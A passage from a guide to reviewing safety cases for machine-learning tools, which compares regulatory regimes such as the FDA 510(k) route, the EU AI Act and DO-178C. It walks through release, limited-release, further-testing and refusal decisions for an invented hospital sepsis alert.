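where P is the confidence that the argument is right, R₁ the risk if it is, and R₂ the risk if it isn't. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that the invented alert will miss no more than 400 sepsis cases a year, and think it would miss about 1,000 if they are mistaken. The expected number is then up to 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 460. The 1,000 is a guess, but asking for it makes the reviewers discuss how badly the alert could fail.

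### What different authorities ask for

Authorities differ in the evidence they want and in whether they require a written safety argument. The committee that writes a prescriptive standard has already debated what evidence a whole class of systems needs. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes this as a generic safety case that the committee generally doesn't record.

| Field and main text | What the developer provides | Who reviews it | Explicit safety argument? |
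| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical devices: the FDA's 510(k) route | Evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | The FDA | Not generally, though some devices have safety cases |
| EU high-risk systems: the AI Act | A risk-management system, technical documentation and an assessment against the Act's requirements | The developer itself for most listed uses; an outside body for some biometric systems and many medical devices | No |
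| Aircraft software: DO-178C (2011) | Evidence for a list of objectives, which is longer for more critical software | The aviation authority and engineers it authorises | No |
| Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) | A safety concept, an analysis of hazards and faults, and test results | The national approval authority or its technical service | Partly, in the safety concept |
| US bank models: SR 11-7 (2011) | Evidence on the model's design, its monitoring and its past predictions | Bank staff independent of the developers; supervisors examine the bank's process | No |

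Almarie and colleagues found that 159 of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 took the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to an earlier device. They identified 141 earlier devices that manufacturers had used for comparison, 50 of which weren't on the FDA's list of machine-learning devices. Equivalence to an earlier device doesn't show that an alert is safe on a particular ward, so a hospital that buys an authorised alert still needs its own review.

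The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment to the Act had entered into force. The invented sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply.

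The aviation software standard DO-178C shows how an authority can match the amount of evidence to the danger. According to Rushby (2017), software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with an independent check. Software whose failure would have only minor effects must meet 26, five of them with an independent check. The standard works well when engineers can trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, but they can't trace requirements to the parameters of a learned model in this way.

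UN Regulation No. 157 covers only one driving function, but UN regulators have drafted broader rules for automated driving that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case. The voluntary standard UL 4600 already calls for one. SR 11-7 comes closest to the review procedure above in one respect, because it called on banks to have competent people with enough influence challenge each model. DO-178C and SR 11-7 are both 15 years old, so developers should check which version or replacement applies to them.

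### Four possible decisions

A reviewer can approve the release, approve it with limits, ask for further testing or refuse it. The table shows what evidence fits each decision, using invented results for version 3 of the sepsis alert.

| Decision | Evidence that fits it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | The exact version meets every requirement in the intended setting, and monitoring covers the remaining doubts | In 500 new sepsis cases, 425 alerts (85%) are timely, 22% of all alerts are right, and no important group does much worse |
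| Release with limits | The evidence is good for part of the intended use, and staff can enforce the limit | The overall results are the same, but the alert catches only 30 of 50 cases among patients on steroids |
| Further testing | A specific question is open, and the answer could change the decision | Only version 2 has results |
| Refusal | The tool fails a requirement, and no acceptable limit or quick repair would fix it | Only 75% of cases get a timely alert, and a lower threshold makes more than 80% of alerts false |

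Any limit on the release has to address the specific doubt about the tool. If the alert is unreliable for patients on steroids, releasing it on only four wards doesn't protect the steroid patients on those wards. The hospital could instead keep a separate sepsis check for them and tell nurses that the absence of an alert is little evidence that these patients don't have sepsis. It would also have to confirm that nurses do the extra check on busy nights, because the instructions alone don't show that they will.

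Further testing is a poor choice if the reviewer can't say what result would lead to approval. It then becomes a way to avoid refusing approval, and the developer may spend a year collecting cases that don't help the reviewer decide. Delaying a good tool also leaves patients without its warnings for longer, as a silent trial does. This can justify a smaller test or a limited release, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

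A reviewer can refuse release if the case has a serious unanswered defeater. The developer is making the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to prove that the tool is dangerous. The reviewer should say which defeater led to the refusal and what evidence would justify reconsidering it, so that the developer doesn't just rewrite the same argument more persuasively.

Whatever the decision, a named person should sign it. NCC Group (2024) suggests a short statement in which the evaluator gives a personal judgement of the system, based on the safety case and other documents they have examined. For the invented sepsis alert, the statement should name version 3, the adult wards, the threshold and any limits, and give a deadline for reviewing the decision again.
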